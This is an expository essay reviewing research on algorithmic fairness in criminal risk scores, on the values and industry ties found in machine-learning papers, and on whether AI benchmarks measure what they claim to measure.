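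Programmers like code that works anywhere, which leads to the portability trap. The same method can rank job applicants and defendants, but a false positive gives an employer an unnecessary interview and may keep a defendant in jail for months. COMPAS itself had spread to sentencing. In Wisconsin, a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's scores rejected a plea deal of a year in county jail and imposed two years in prison for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Brennan then testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months and said that this would probably have been the original sentence without the score.

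The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. In law, whether a decision is discriminatory often depends on how it was made. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason can be legal, although the outcome is the same. American regulators also have a guideline that an employer's selection rate for one group should be at least 80% of the rate for another. Researchers turned this into a fairness criterion, but in law, failing to meet it doesn't settle the case. The employer can reply that its hiring test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can point to a less discriminatory alternative. People also keep changing their minds about what counts as discrimination, while a program keeps applying the definition built into it.

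The ripple effect trap is to forget that a new tool changes how people behave. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because it comes from a private company. A dangerousness score may also lead judges to think more about preventing crime and less about rehabilitation or the other purposes of punishment. Finally, the solutionism trap is to begin with a tool and never ask whether the court needs one.

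Selbst and colleagues support their account of the framing trap with research showing that judges follow risk scores inconsistently. Much of the rest of their case is argument and analogy from the history of technology, and they don't estimate how often supposedly fair tools have failed because of the traps they describe. They propose a fairly moderate remedy, asking researchers to include at least one social element, such as the judge's response, in the system they analyse. They also say researchers can avoid the formalism trap without giving up mathematics.

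### The defence of formal work

Abebe and colleagues wrote partly in reply to such criticism. They had a stake in the matter, since the group included Kleinberg and Raghavan, who had helped prove one of the impossibility theorems, and Barocas, the other organiser of the first FAT/ML workshop. They concede that adjusting a decision rule can distract from deeper causes. For instance, a university that equalises its offers across groups may feel less pressure to help improve schools in poor neighbourhoods. Even so, they think mathematics can help people who want larger changes.

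One way is to show what technology can't do. An impossibility theorem applies to every possible risk score, so opponents don't have to find a separate flaw in each product. Abebe and colleagues also describe a plan by the American immigration agency ICE to predict which visa applicants would contribute positively to society. Computing experts told the agency that no method could do this reliably, and it later dropped the plan.

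Writing a formula also requires an institution to specify what it wants. Some pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, although the legal concern is whether they will flee or commit violence. Many defendants miss court because they have no transport or got the time wrong. Once the tool's makers write down what it predicts, a defence lawyer can challenge that choice. Similarly, a government that wants to subsidise households at risk of suddenly losing income could try to minimise the number of families in trouble or to protect the family at greatest risk. In some cases, these two aims rank households in exactly opposite orders.

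The same paper acknowledges that an employer can aim for the 80% figure and ignore other kinds of discrimination. It also acknowledges that pointing out a tool's errors can help its maker perfect it, as some feared with *Gender Shades*. Technical criticism can help stop a project, as it did in the ICE case, but a few selected successes don't show how often this happens.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) proposes a bigger change, which it calls "substantive algorithmic fairness". Researchers would judge an algorithm by whether it helps to reduce social hierarchies, and the communities concerned would have a say in whether to use one at all. An example in Chouldechova's paper shows why it matters how an algorithm is used. American federal probation officers have a risk tool meant to direct help to high-risk people, so a false positive may get someone unnecessary support instead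 of a longer sentence. The theorem still applies, but unequal false positive rates do much less damage. The proposal's weakness is that courts have to decide about the defendants they have now, and if they estimate risk at all, they still have to choose which errors to equalise.

### The field's own datasets

Responsible AI researchers often criticise their colleagues for testing methods on whatever dataset earlier papers used. Laufer and colleagues found that some of these researchers did the same. Of the 224 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021, 75 used an off-the-shelf dataset, most often Adult (14 papers), COMPAS (13) or German Credit (8). Only 23 used original real-world data. These numbers are small relative to the whole conference because so many of its papers were legal, philosophical or qualitative. But more than a third of the papers that used off-the-shelf data used Adult or COMPAS,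 unless several used both.

None of the three datasets is a good guide to present-day unfairness. Adult comes from a 1994 American census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit describes 1,000 loans from a German bank in the 1970s. The COMPAS data has the problem with arrests that Chouldechova described. It also contains errors because ProPublica had to match people to their criminal records by name and date of birth. ProPublica found mistakes in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

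Two papers responded in 2021. *Retiring Adult*, by Ding, Hardt and colleagues, showed that the unfairness a researcher measures on the Adult dataset depends heavily on its $50,000 income threshold, which few of the women and Black people in the data reached. Ding and colleagues also released larger, more recent census data covering every American state, with several prediction tasks. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao and colleagues doubted that better data alone would solve the problem in criminal justice. They argued that arrest records reflect what police and prosecutors do, so a method that scores well on them won't necessarily make a court fairer. Their objection is more fundamental, because Ding and colleagues improved the benchmark but kept the practice of comparing methods on shared data.

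Many respondents to Laufer and colleagues' questionnaire noticed how narrow the research was. One complained that technical approaches to fairness covered little of what the word means in law and politics. Others warned of "fair-washing", in which a company uses a narrow criterion to excuse what it already does, and some were uneasy about the influence of industry. Because so few people replied, those who cared most about the conference's faults may be over-represented.

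The narrowness may also be political. Most respondents chose "liberal" to describe their politics, the most common write-in answer was "socialist", and none declared themselves conservative or libertarian. Few of the papers treated fairness as correct procedure or as reward in proportion to what people contribute. People on the right often understand fairness as proportional reward, so a more politically mixed community might have studied different criteria. The questionnaire is too small to test this.

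### Has the balance shifted?

The focus areas of FAccT's 2026 papers indicate that the conference has moved some way from defining fairness to testing real systems. The wider literature has changed less. *Whose fairness?* (2026) sorted 692 papers on AI bias by subject and found that 46.1% dealt with general fairness and methods for reducing bias, without a particular application. Another 21.8% were about language models and language technology, and 16.6% were about health. The number of papers a year roughly tripled between 2021 and 2025, so the number of general-purpose papers of the sort that Selbst and colleagues criticised has probably grown too.

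In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 43 papers on trustworthiness from the FAccT and AIES conferences and concluded that researchers still often put technical precision ahead of social and ethical questions. The sample was small and limited to one topic, so this may not hold for the conferences as a whole. They also started from the view that purely technical accounts of trust are inadequate.

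Formal work has absorbed some of the criticism. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) faults earlier research for relying on "fragile simplifications". One is comparing a single fairness score with a fixed threshold. In a small group, such as older women of one ethnic minority, chance alone can push the score past the threshold, so Ferrara uses statistical tests that account for the size of the group. Another is treating people as unconnected individuals. A route-planning app can be accurate for every driver and still ruin a neighbourhood's shops by sending all the traffic elsewhere, so Ferrara also studies fairness across whole networks. This work covers more of the social setting than the COMPAS theorems did, though most of the remedies are still mathematical.

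## What does mainstream machine-learning research reward?

Fairness researchers found a place at machine-learning conferences partly because they brought theorems and algorithms. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, presented at FAccT in 2022, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the field's best-known papers sentence by sentence to work out what else the field values.

### A hundred papers, sentence by sentence

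Birhane and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They left a ten-year gap to avoid mistaking a passing fashion for a lasting value. They chose highly cited papers because other researchers imitate them, and conference papers because authors must decide what to emphasise within the page limit. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated over 3,500 sentences.

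In this study, a "value" is any property that is presented as desirable for research in a sentence of a paper. The team began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them. They eventually checked each sentence for 75 values, then merged similar ones, such as "accuracy" and "performance", and reported 59. They also graded each paper on how well it connected its project to a social need and how fully it discussed possible harm.

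Pairs of annotators read 40% of the papers, which shows how much the results depend on the reader. The pairs agreed on the values 87% of the time, but chance alone would produce high agreement because most values are absent from most sentences. Two people who each ticked a box at random a tenth of the time would agree in 82% of cases. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.45 for the values in each paper, which counts as moderate, 0.60 for the grades for social need and 0.79 for the grades for harm. The annotators also largely agreed on which values were most common.

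Performance appeared most often, in 96% of the papers. Generalization, meaning that a method also works on new data or new tasks, appeared in 89%, followed by building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Authors seldom explained why anyone outside the field would want their results. In 68% of the papers they mentioned no need in society. Another 17% named a need without explaining how the work would meet it, 11% gave some explanation, and 4% gave a rigorous one. Authors addressed possible harm in only two papers (2%), mentioning it in passing in one and discussing it in the other. NeurIPS first asked authors for a statement on broader impact in 2020, after all of these papers had appeared.

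Moderate agreement on individual values is a real weakness when comparing the popularity of novelty and efficiency, but it matters much less for the difference between 96% and zero. The absence of justice and autonomy is probably the firmest result in the study, because the team looked for both from the start and a single sentence would apparently have been enough for a paper to count.

The absence is harder to interpret. A paper proving that an algorithm converges may have no particular application, and mathematicians are not normally expected to supply one. But some of the sampled papers were about swapping faces, synthesising video or identifying people in images, and they did not discuss misuse either. Birhane and colleagues did not compare machine learning with other sciences, so their figures can't show that it is unusually inward-looking.

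The choice of sample causes another difficulty, because record scores attract citations and highly cited papers will therefore tend to contain many claims about performance. Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers on purpose and do not present them as typical of the field. But showing that the field *rewards* performance would also require reading papers that nobody cited. If 96% of those make claims about performance as well, then such claims are a requirement for publication and something else makes a paper highly cited.

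### Who writes and pays for the papers

Birhane and colleagues also recorded where the authors worked and which funders they named. "Big tech" in the table means fifteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei.

| Share of the sampled papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author at any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author at a big-tech company | 13% | 47% |
| An author at, or funding from, any company | 45% | 79% |
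| An author at, or funding from, a big-tech company | 21% | 66% |

The 21% and 66% must be shares of the whole sample, as the team treats them in its results, although the paper's introduction could be read as giving shares of the company-linked papers only. If only 21% of the company-linked papers from 2008/09 had ties to big tech, that would be about 9% of the sample, which is less than the 13% that had a big-tech author.

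The big-tech figures probably exaggerate the rise somewhat, because the list of companies suits the later period better than the earlier one. It includes OpenAI, which didn't exist in 2008, and leaves out Yahoo, which had a large research laboratory at the time. The figures for all companies don't have this problem, and they also rose steeply. Most of the later papers (81%) still had ties to a university, but of all the papers with university authors, 80% came from institutions ranked in the world's top 50.

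Company researchers are more prominent among the most cited papers than in the field generally. Birhane and colleagues cite an automated count by Ahmed and Wahed, who found company authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019, up from 10% at both in 2005.

Much of the growth in industry involvement came from collaboration with universities. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and the computer-vision conference CVPR between 2015 and 2019. The share with both university and company authors grew by 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share written entirely at universities shrank by 2.9 points a year and the share written entirely at companies hardly changed. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers named a company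 in their acknowledgements, which could reflect a grant or only a colleague's help. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

Counts of direct funding are much lower. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that 4% of papers at ten leading AI conferences, excluding NeurIPS, acknowledged company funding in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. They treat these numbers as a lower bound. An engineer at Google usually has a salary and no grant to acknowledge, so these counts miss much of companies' in-house research. Company-funded papers were also more likely to be widely cited. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of them reached the study's threshold for high impact, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no declared funding.

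Company involvement may since have levelled off. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, classified AI preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) from 2021 to 2025 by institution. They couldn't identify the institutions behind about a third of the papers, so they checked 50 of these from each year by hand. If those samples are representative, company researchers contributed to roughly 36% of preprints in both 2021 and 2025, while the yearly total more than tripled. Anyone can post a preprint, so we can't infer from this who writes the papers that matter most. It is also becoming harder to separate company researchers from university researchers. According to AI World's analysis of NeurIPS 2025 papers, many leading authors now hold both a university post and a position at a major AI laboratory.

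### Does efficiency favour the powerful?

Birhane and colleagues think the values and the company ties are connected. In their view, researchers define performance, generalization and efficiency in ways that benefit institutions that already have money and power, even though these terms look purely technical.

The papers that Birhane and colleagues sampled mostly presented efficiency as a way to train bigger models or process more data with the same resources. Efficient methods use less data, memory, time or energy, so they ought to help people who have little of these, but only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. None gave evidence that the savings would help poorly funded groups or reduce carbon emissions. Birhane and colleagues compare this use of efficiency to Jevons's paradox, named after the Victorian economist who argued that better steam engines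 would make Britain burn more coal.

They make a similar point about performance. The usual accuracy score counts every test example equally, so a program that is right 99% of the time for nine-tenths of the population and 70% of the time for everyone else still scores about 96%. An author could instead report accuracy for the worst-served group, as fairness researchers often do, but none of the 100 papers discussed this choice. Such tests also require big datasets, which gives an advantage to whoever can afford to collect them.

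Dotan and Milli (2019) had already made a historical version of this case in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, which examines why the field turned to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The shift is usually credited to AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up. But one laboratory had won four other computer-vision contests with deep learning in the sixteen months before that, and few people changed direction because of it.

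Dotan and Milli think the size of the dataset made the difference. ImageNet's 2010 contest used about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, while the older PASCAL contest had 19,737 images in 20 categories. Deep learning does worse than some other methods when data is scarce but overtakes them as the data grows, and it also needs a lot of computing power. So by treating ImageNet as the contest that counted, researchers also chose to compare methods under conditions that suited deep learning. The computing power used for the most prominent results had doubled about every two years before 2012, but afterwards it doubled about every three and a half months. Dotan and Milli think that accepting this way of measuring progress also means accepting that research will depend on a few rich companies, use a lot of energy and require mass collection of personal data.

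Dotan later co-wrote the study of 100 papers with five others, so the two works are less independent than they might seem.

Dotan and Milli explain well why success on one benchmark can't by itself justify reorganising a whole field. Their account is less convincing as a reason to think that another choice would have been just as good. Researchers in 2012 hoped that success on ImageNet would carry over to other problems. Dotan and Milli mention causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning as areas where deep learning was still doing less well, and it has since advanced a long way in those too. The researchers who bet on scale were right about what it could do. That doesn't settle whether the results were worth the loss of privacy or the concentration of power, a question Dotan and Milli say the field never asked.

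The argument about efficiency has its own weakness, because cheaper methods help small laboratories as well as large ones. Birhane and colleagues quote a complaint that an automated way of designing neural networks needed 450 graphics processors for three or four days. Google could pay for that but most universities could not, so a cheaper version would probably be worth more to the universities. Large companies might still gain more overall by spending the savings on bigger models. Finding out would require a study of who used the efficient methods and what they did with them, because the wording of the original papers doesn't show this.

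The study also doesn't show whether companies gave the field its values. Birhane and colleagues write only that the company presence is "consistent with" values that centralise power. The values seem to have come first, since the practice of ranking systems by score goes back to American government programmes of the 1980s, when few of today's big-tech companies existed. Companies may also have hired successful researchers because those researchers were already good at raising scores.

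If working for a company made researchers neglect social questions, company papers should mention them less. Hagendorff and Meding searched for terms such as "fairness", "privacy", "security" and "ethic", and the difference between company and university papers was only about three percentage points. Word counts are a rough test, since a paper on computer security may have nothing to do with ethics, but the small difference makes it hard to blame the neglect of social questions on company researchers alone.

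Companies may have had more influence on which subjects everyone studies. Hagendorff and Meding found that two fashionable topics, reinforcement learning and adversarial methods, appeared in university papers about two years after they appeared in company papers. Company papers also received more citations in every year the study covered. If university researchers are following the companies' lead, the two groups would write about similar subjects, and comparing their papers would not reveal the influence.

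### What has changed since 2019

The newest papers that Birhane and colleagues studied are now seven years old. Nobody seems to have repeated their close reading on recent papers, but other researchers have used software to search far larger collections for similar signs of what the field rewards.

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. Assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences by whether they expressed an ethical or social concern, and the researchers trained a program to label the rest. They counted a paper's authors as a purely technical team if at least 90% of every member's earlier papers were in computer science or engineering.

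Teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities were still much more likely to study a social question, which was the main subject of 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for purely technical teams. But purely technical teams wrote 71.2% of socially concerned sentences in 2024, up from 49.0% in 2014, while the share written by teams with a social scientist or humanist fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

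Computer scientists were doing more of the work on social concerns, but the field as a whole was not paying noticeably more attention to society. Over the same ten years, the share of sentences expressing social concern rose and fell with no clear trend, and technical teams' share of all papers didn't change significantly. Together, these results imply that the amount of discussion about society in an average technical paper grew by somewhat under half between 2014 and 2024, while everyone else's contribution shrank.

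Some of that shift may come from how Markus and colleagues classified people. A sociologist who publishes mainly at computing conferences could easily count as a computer scientist, and the researchers acknowledge that the growth of computational social science may explain part of the result. They also suggest that impact statements and ethics workshops may have changed the culture, or that language models have made it easier for technical researchers to turn to practical problems.

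Their idea of social concern is also much broader than the one Birhane and colleagues used, since it includes work on healthcare and misinformation. Medical imaging was one of the most common topics. A paper that raises the accuracy of a tumour detector by one point would qualify even if its authors never considered which patients the detector might fail. The collection included a section on computers and society but left out the separate section for machine learning, where many NeurIPS and ICML authors post their work. The study is good evidence that more technical researchers now connect their work to some social purpose, but it provides little evidence about whether they have become more willing to discuss harm.

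Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, stayed closer to the original question. They reduced the list to ten values, including performance, novelty, fairness and benefit to society, and searched for them in 226,600 abstracts from 86 conferences and journals between 2013 and 2022. Birhane and colleagues had tried something similar in an appendix and got poor results for most values. Jiang and colleagues did better with simple lists of words and phrases, with F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. An F1 score falls when a program misses examples or raises false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. *Research Borderlands* (2025) has since used the same ten values to compare how different research communities present their work.

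Jiang and colleagues did not select papers by citations, and authors in computer vision and other AI subfields still stood out for emphasising performance, generalizability and novelty. This suggests that these values are common well beyond a hundred famous papers. Researchers in operating systems and computer architecture also stressed performance and efficiency. Machine learning seems to have inherited some of its priorities from computing in general, so those priorities are harder to attribute to the interests of today's AI companies.

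Over the ten years, seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts. Such a broad increase may just mean that authors have learned to advertise their work more explicitly. Abstracts are also a poor place to look for doubts, since authors use them to persuade people to read on. Authors are more likely to discuss possible harm at the end of a paper, where this method would miss it.

The field's habits can change. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. At NeurIPS, that share was already growing by about five percentage points a year before the conference introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and it grew at about the same rate afterwards.

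Researchers who share their code often gain by the field's existing standards, because others can run it, compare it with their own method and cite the paper. A frank paragraph about misuse doesn't attract citations in this way, and it may give a reviewer something to object to.

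## Do benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Machine-learning researchers usually report performance as a benchmark score, and a score can be accurate without meaning what readers assume. In one case, researchers trained a program to find collapsed lungs in X-rays, and it did very well on the test. But doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in the training data showed one. The program had learned to look for the tube. When the researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by over 20%. A hospital would want such a program mainly for untreated patients, who don't have a drain.

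*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses this case to show how a program can pass a test without doing the task. The test had poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A test can be consistent without being valid. If a school used head size to measure its pupils' intelligence, it would get nearly the same numbers every time, but they wouldn't show how intelligent the pupils were.

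### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues took the title of their 2021 paper from a children's book in which the Sesame Street monster Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for particular things, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think benchmarks of general ability have the same problem, because researchers treat a score on one finite dataset as a measure of "visual understanding" or "language understanding". They don't object to testing whether a program can do a practical task such as transcribing speech, the kind of task the Common Task Framework was designed for.

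Raji and colleagues' first case is ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous. One of its creators later described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. But its categories, which range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", came from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The full ImageNet database also included insulting labels for people. Raji and colleagues argue that anyone seriously trying to test vision in general would start from a theory of what seeing involves and choose tasks to match.

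GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), their second case, is a set of eight or nine language tasks. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down mostly on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve. Half of the main tasks involve judging the logical relation between sentences. None covers pragmatics, the study of what speakers imply without saying it. GLUE also mixes knowledge of language with knowledge of the world, although a person can speak perfect English and still not know that penguins can't fly.

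Both benchmarks also obscure where their data came from. About 45% of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching the web in Hindi would have turned up very different pictures of a wedding, or even of spice. GLUE tests only English, although its name refers to language in general. Companies have used such scores to make large claims. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, in January 2021, the company called this a milestone toward general AI.

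Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger benchmark would help. They want benchmarks for concrete, limited tasks and other methods for broader questions. For example, researchers could write test items that each probe one skill, study the errors a system makes, or remove one of its parts to see what that part contributed.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" relies mainly on two famous cases, ImageNet and GLUE, and on how people talked about them. It does not measure how well scores on either benchmark carry over to other tests. Even an arbitrary collection of tasks can be informative. School subjects were not derived from a theory of the mind, but pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the same is true of AI benchmarks.

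### From a concept to a number

Raji and colleagues doubt that any dataset can capture a general ability. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, are more hopeful about measuring abstract qualities. They point out that social scientists have measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years, and borrow a four-level method from social science. Their main example is a company that wants to know how much demeaning text about social groups its chatbot produces.

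The first level is the background concept, which includes everything that anyone might mean by demeaning text. People disagree about it, so the company has to narrow it down. The second level is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to things an observer can find. The company might choose three groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might then list patterns that linguists and psychologists have identified as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. Finally, it would decide how to combine these patterns, for instance by counting their total occurrences.

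The third level is the instrument, the people and procedures used for the counting. The company has to decide whether to hire linguists, members of the groups concerned or cheaper online workers, and it has to write instructions for them. The last level is the measurement, the number the company gets when it applies the instrument to a sample of the chatbot's answers.

People without technical training can most easily contribute at the second level, the definition. A disabled person might explain that calling disabled people "inspirational" can be demeaning, or a colleague might notice that the list of patterns doesn't include slurs. Both would be pointing out faults in the definition. A bug that leaves one pattern out of the total is a fault in the instrument, and a programmer has to fix it.

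Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often skip the second level and go straight from a vague idea to a dataset. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models repeat stereotypes, start from general definitions and leave online workers to decide much of the rest. The workers may disagree about whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype, so it is unclear what the scores mean.

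The same paper lists several ways to check a finished measurement, two of which are especially useful for judging AI benchmarks. *Convergent validity* means the results agree with those of other good tests of the same thing. *Discriminant validity* means they don't agree too closely with tests of something else. If the company's count of demeaning text goes up whenever the chatbot sounds angry, it may be measuring anger instead. Two other checks are whether the measurement predicts anything outside the test and what happens when people act on it. For example, a filter designed to remove demeaning text might also block advice to a disabled user who wants to write about their own life.

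Most of the researchers who wrote the paper work at Microsoft Research, and some of the examples come from their own work in industry. They present no trial showing that benchmarks designed this way are better, and they admit that persuading the field to adopt the method would take a lot of work. The method's clearest benefit is that benchmark makers must write down what they think they are measuring, which gives others a specific claim to dispute.

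### What an average hides

Even a well-defined test can mislead if it reports only an average. Suppose 90% of the items in a test concern group A and 10% concern group B, and two models get these results:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on group A (90% of items) | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on group B (10% of items) | 55% | 90% |
| Overall score | 91% | 90% |

Model 1 scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91 and ranks first on the leaderboard. But it is wrong about group B 45% of the time, four and a half times as often as Model 2. The ranking depends on how many people from each group the test's makers happened to include. If group B made up more than 12.5% of the items, Model 2 would rank first.

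The average also affects what researchers work on. In this test, each extra percentage point of accuracy on group A adds 0.9 points to the overall score, while a point on group B adds only 0.1. A team could gain one point overall by raising Model 1's accuracy on group B from 55% to 65%, or by raising its accuracy on group A from 95% to just over 96%. Which is easier would depend on the system, but both raise the leaderboard score equally, even though the first helps the people the model serves worst.

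Averaging across different tasks causes a similar problem. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom needs at least 99%. An average of the two scores would be of little use to a botanist or a mushroom picker.

Benchmark makers can address much of this by publishing a separate result for each group, but they need to know which group each item belongs to and must decide in advance which groups to check.

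### How common the faults are

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such problems in far more benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 papers about benchmarks and language models. The team used a language model to screen out unsuitable papers, which left 522, and 29 experts read these and kept 445. The experts answered 21 questions about how each benchmark's makers defined, built, scored and justified it.

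| What the experts found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Error margins or statistical tests for comparing results | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of qualities that people understand in different ways, such as "harmlessness". At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on data chosen because it was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that several benchmarks reuse. Pupils sit it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score therefore may not show how the model would do with larger numbers.

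Missing error margins are probably the easiest fault to fix. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, chance alone could easily move its score by almost two points in either direction. On a test of that size, the one-point difference between the two models in the earlier example could be luck, and leaderboards often rank models on differences that small.

These figures show how carefully researchers justify their benchmarks, not how many benchmarks are invalid, since a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never explain why. The experts also had to use their judgement, and when two of them read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.52). The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which are now among the most influential.

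Bean and colleagues are fairly generous to individual benchmarks. They judged GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but were more doubtful about it as a test of logical reasoning. They also noted that models did worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

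This problem, called contamination, is one of many that Eriksson and colleagues describe in their review of about 100 critical studies. In 2023, for instance, two researchers tested GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It regularly solved those posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, so it had probably memorised the answers. Another study compared the AI tools that doctors said they needed with the existing medical benchmarks, and found none for the most urgently requested tasks. Such problems can now have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act relies partly on benchmarks to determine which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk".

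Eriksson and colleagues found studies by following citations from well-known critical papers, and they included only work mainly about the faults of benchmarks. Their review is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often each problem occurs.

### The case for benchmarks

The strongest reason for shared tests is that researchers fool themselves without them. A method's inventors want it to work and know which examples suit it. In Orr and Kang's account of the 1960s punch cards, for example, the rival method did far worse on the cards than its inventors had reported. A shared test with hidden answers prevents laboratories from marking their own work, at least if all competitors have equal access to it.

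Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a more recent example from sociology, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers used records of more than 4,200 American families, collected over 15 years, to predict how the children were doing at age 15. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no improvement on guessing the average. Researchers submitted 160 models, and the best scores were only 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs.

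These benchmark results gave critics of predictive software some of their best evidence. They don't prove that lives are unpredictable, because the records covered few families compared with the 12,942 facts recorded about each one. But Freiesleben and Zezulka think governments should take the results as a warning before basing policies on such predictions.

Scores also tend to rank models correctly even when they are too high. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

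Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had tuned their models to the original test images by reusing them for years, the newest models should have lost much of their lead on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress had been real.

Later work extended this result to less similar data. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when other researchers tested 16 models on different image-recognition tasks, the models' ranking stayed almost the same. Moritz Hardt and Salaudeen then took six algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet and trained them on ImageNot, a dataset designed as an alternative. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet, but the algorithms brought similar improvements. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a stable ranking is enough to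 justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress, even if nobody should take its error rate literally.

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this into a more general defence. They argue that a benchmark's validity depends on what someone infers from the score. ImageNet scores are good evidence of how a model will do on similar images. Comparing models on other kinds of images takes additional evidence, which the ranking studies provide. The scores are weaker evidence of how well a model recognises images in general, partly because about 20% of the pictures could reasonably have more than one label. Raji and colleagues object mostly to this last kind of inference, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

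The defence has limits. In the example of groups A and B, Model 1 would probably come first again on any new test with the same 90:10 mix, and the stable ranking would still hide the failures on group B. Rankings are also less stable for some kinds of test. In the Fragile Families Challenge, repeatedly resampling the evaluation data changed the winner for school grades more than half the time.

With language models, the wording of a question can also affect the result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of three models with those of HELM, a large project for evaluating language models. The rankings agreed strongly on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the average was only 0.25 on four others, where models had to write an answer that exactly matched a label. The likely reason is that HELM put sample questions and answers in its prompts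 and the new study did not. A good benchmark should not depend on such details of the prompt, although with only three models, swapping two of them would have changed the figures a lot.

### One general ability or many?

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that a language model's scores on some benchmarks often predict its scores on others, although Raji and colleagues' museum comparison suggests that success on one benchmark shouldn't tell us much about another. The study introduced BenchPress, a program that uses a model's scores on five benchmarks, together with other models' results, to predict its scores on the rest. The typical error was about four points. In a related test, when two models' actual scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predicted scores put them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

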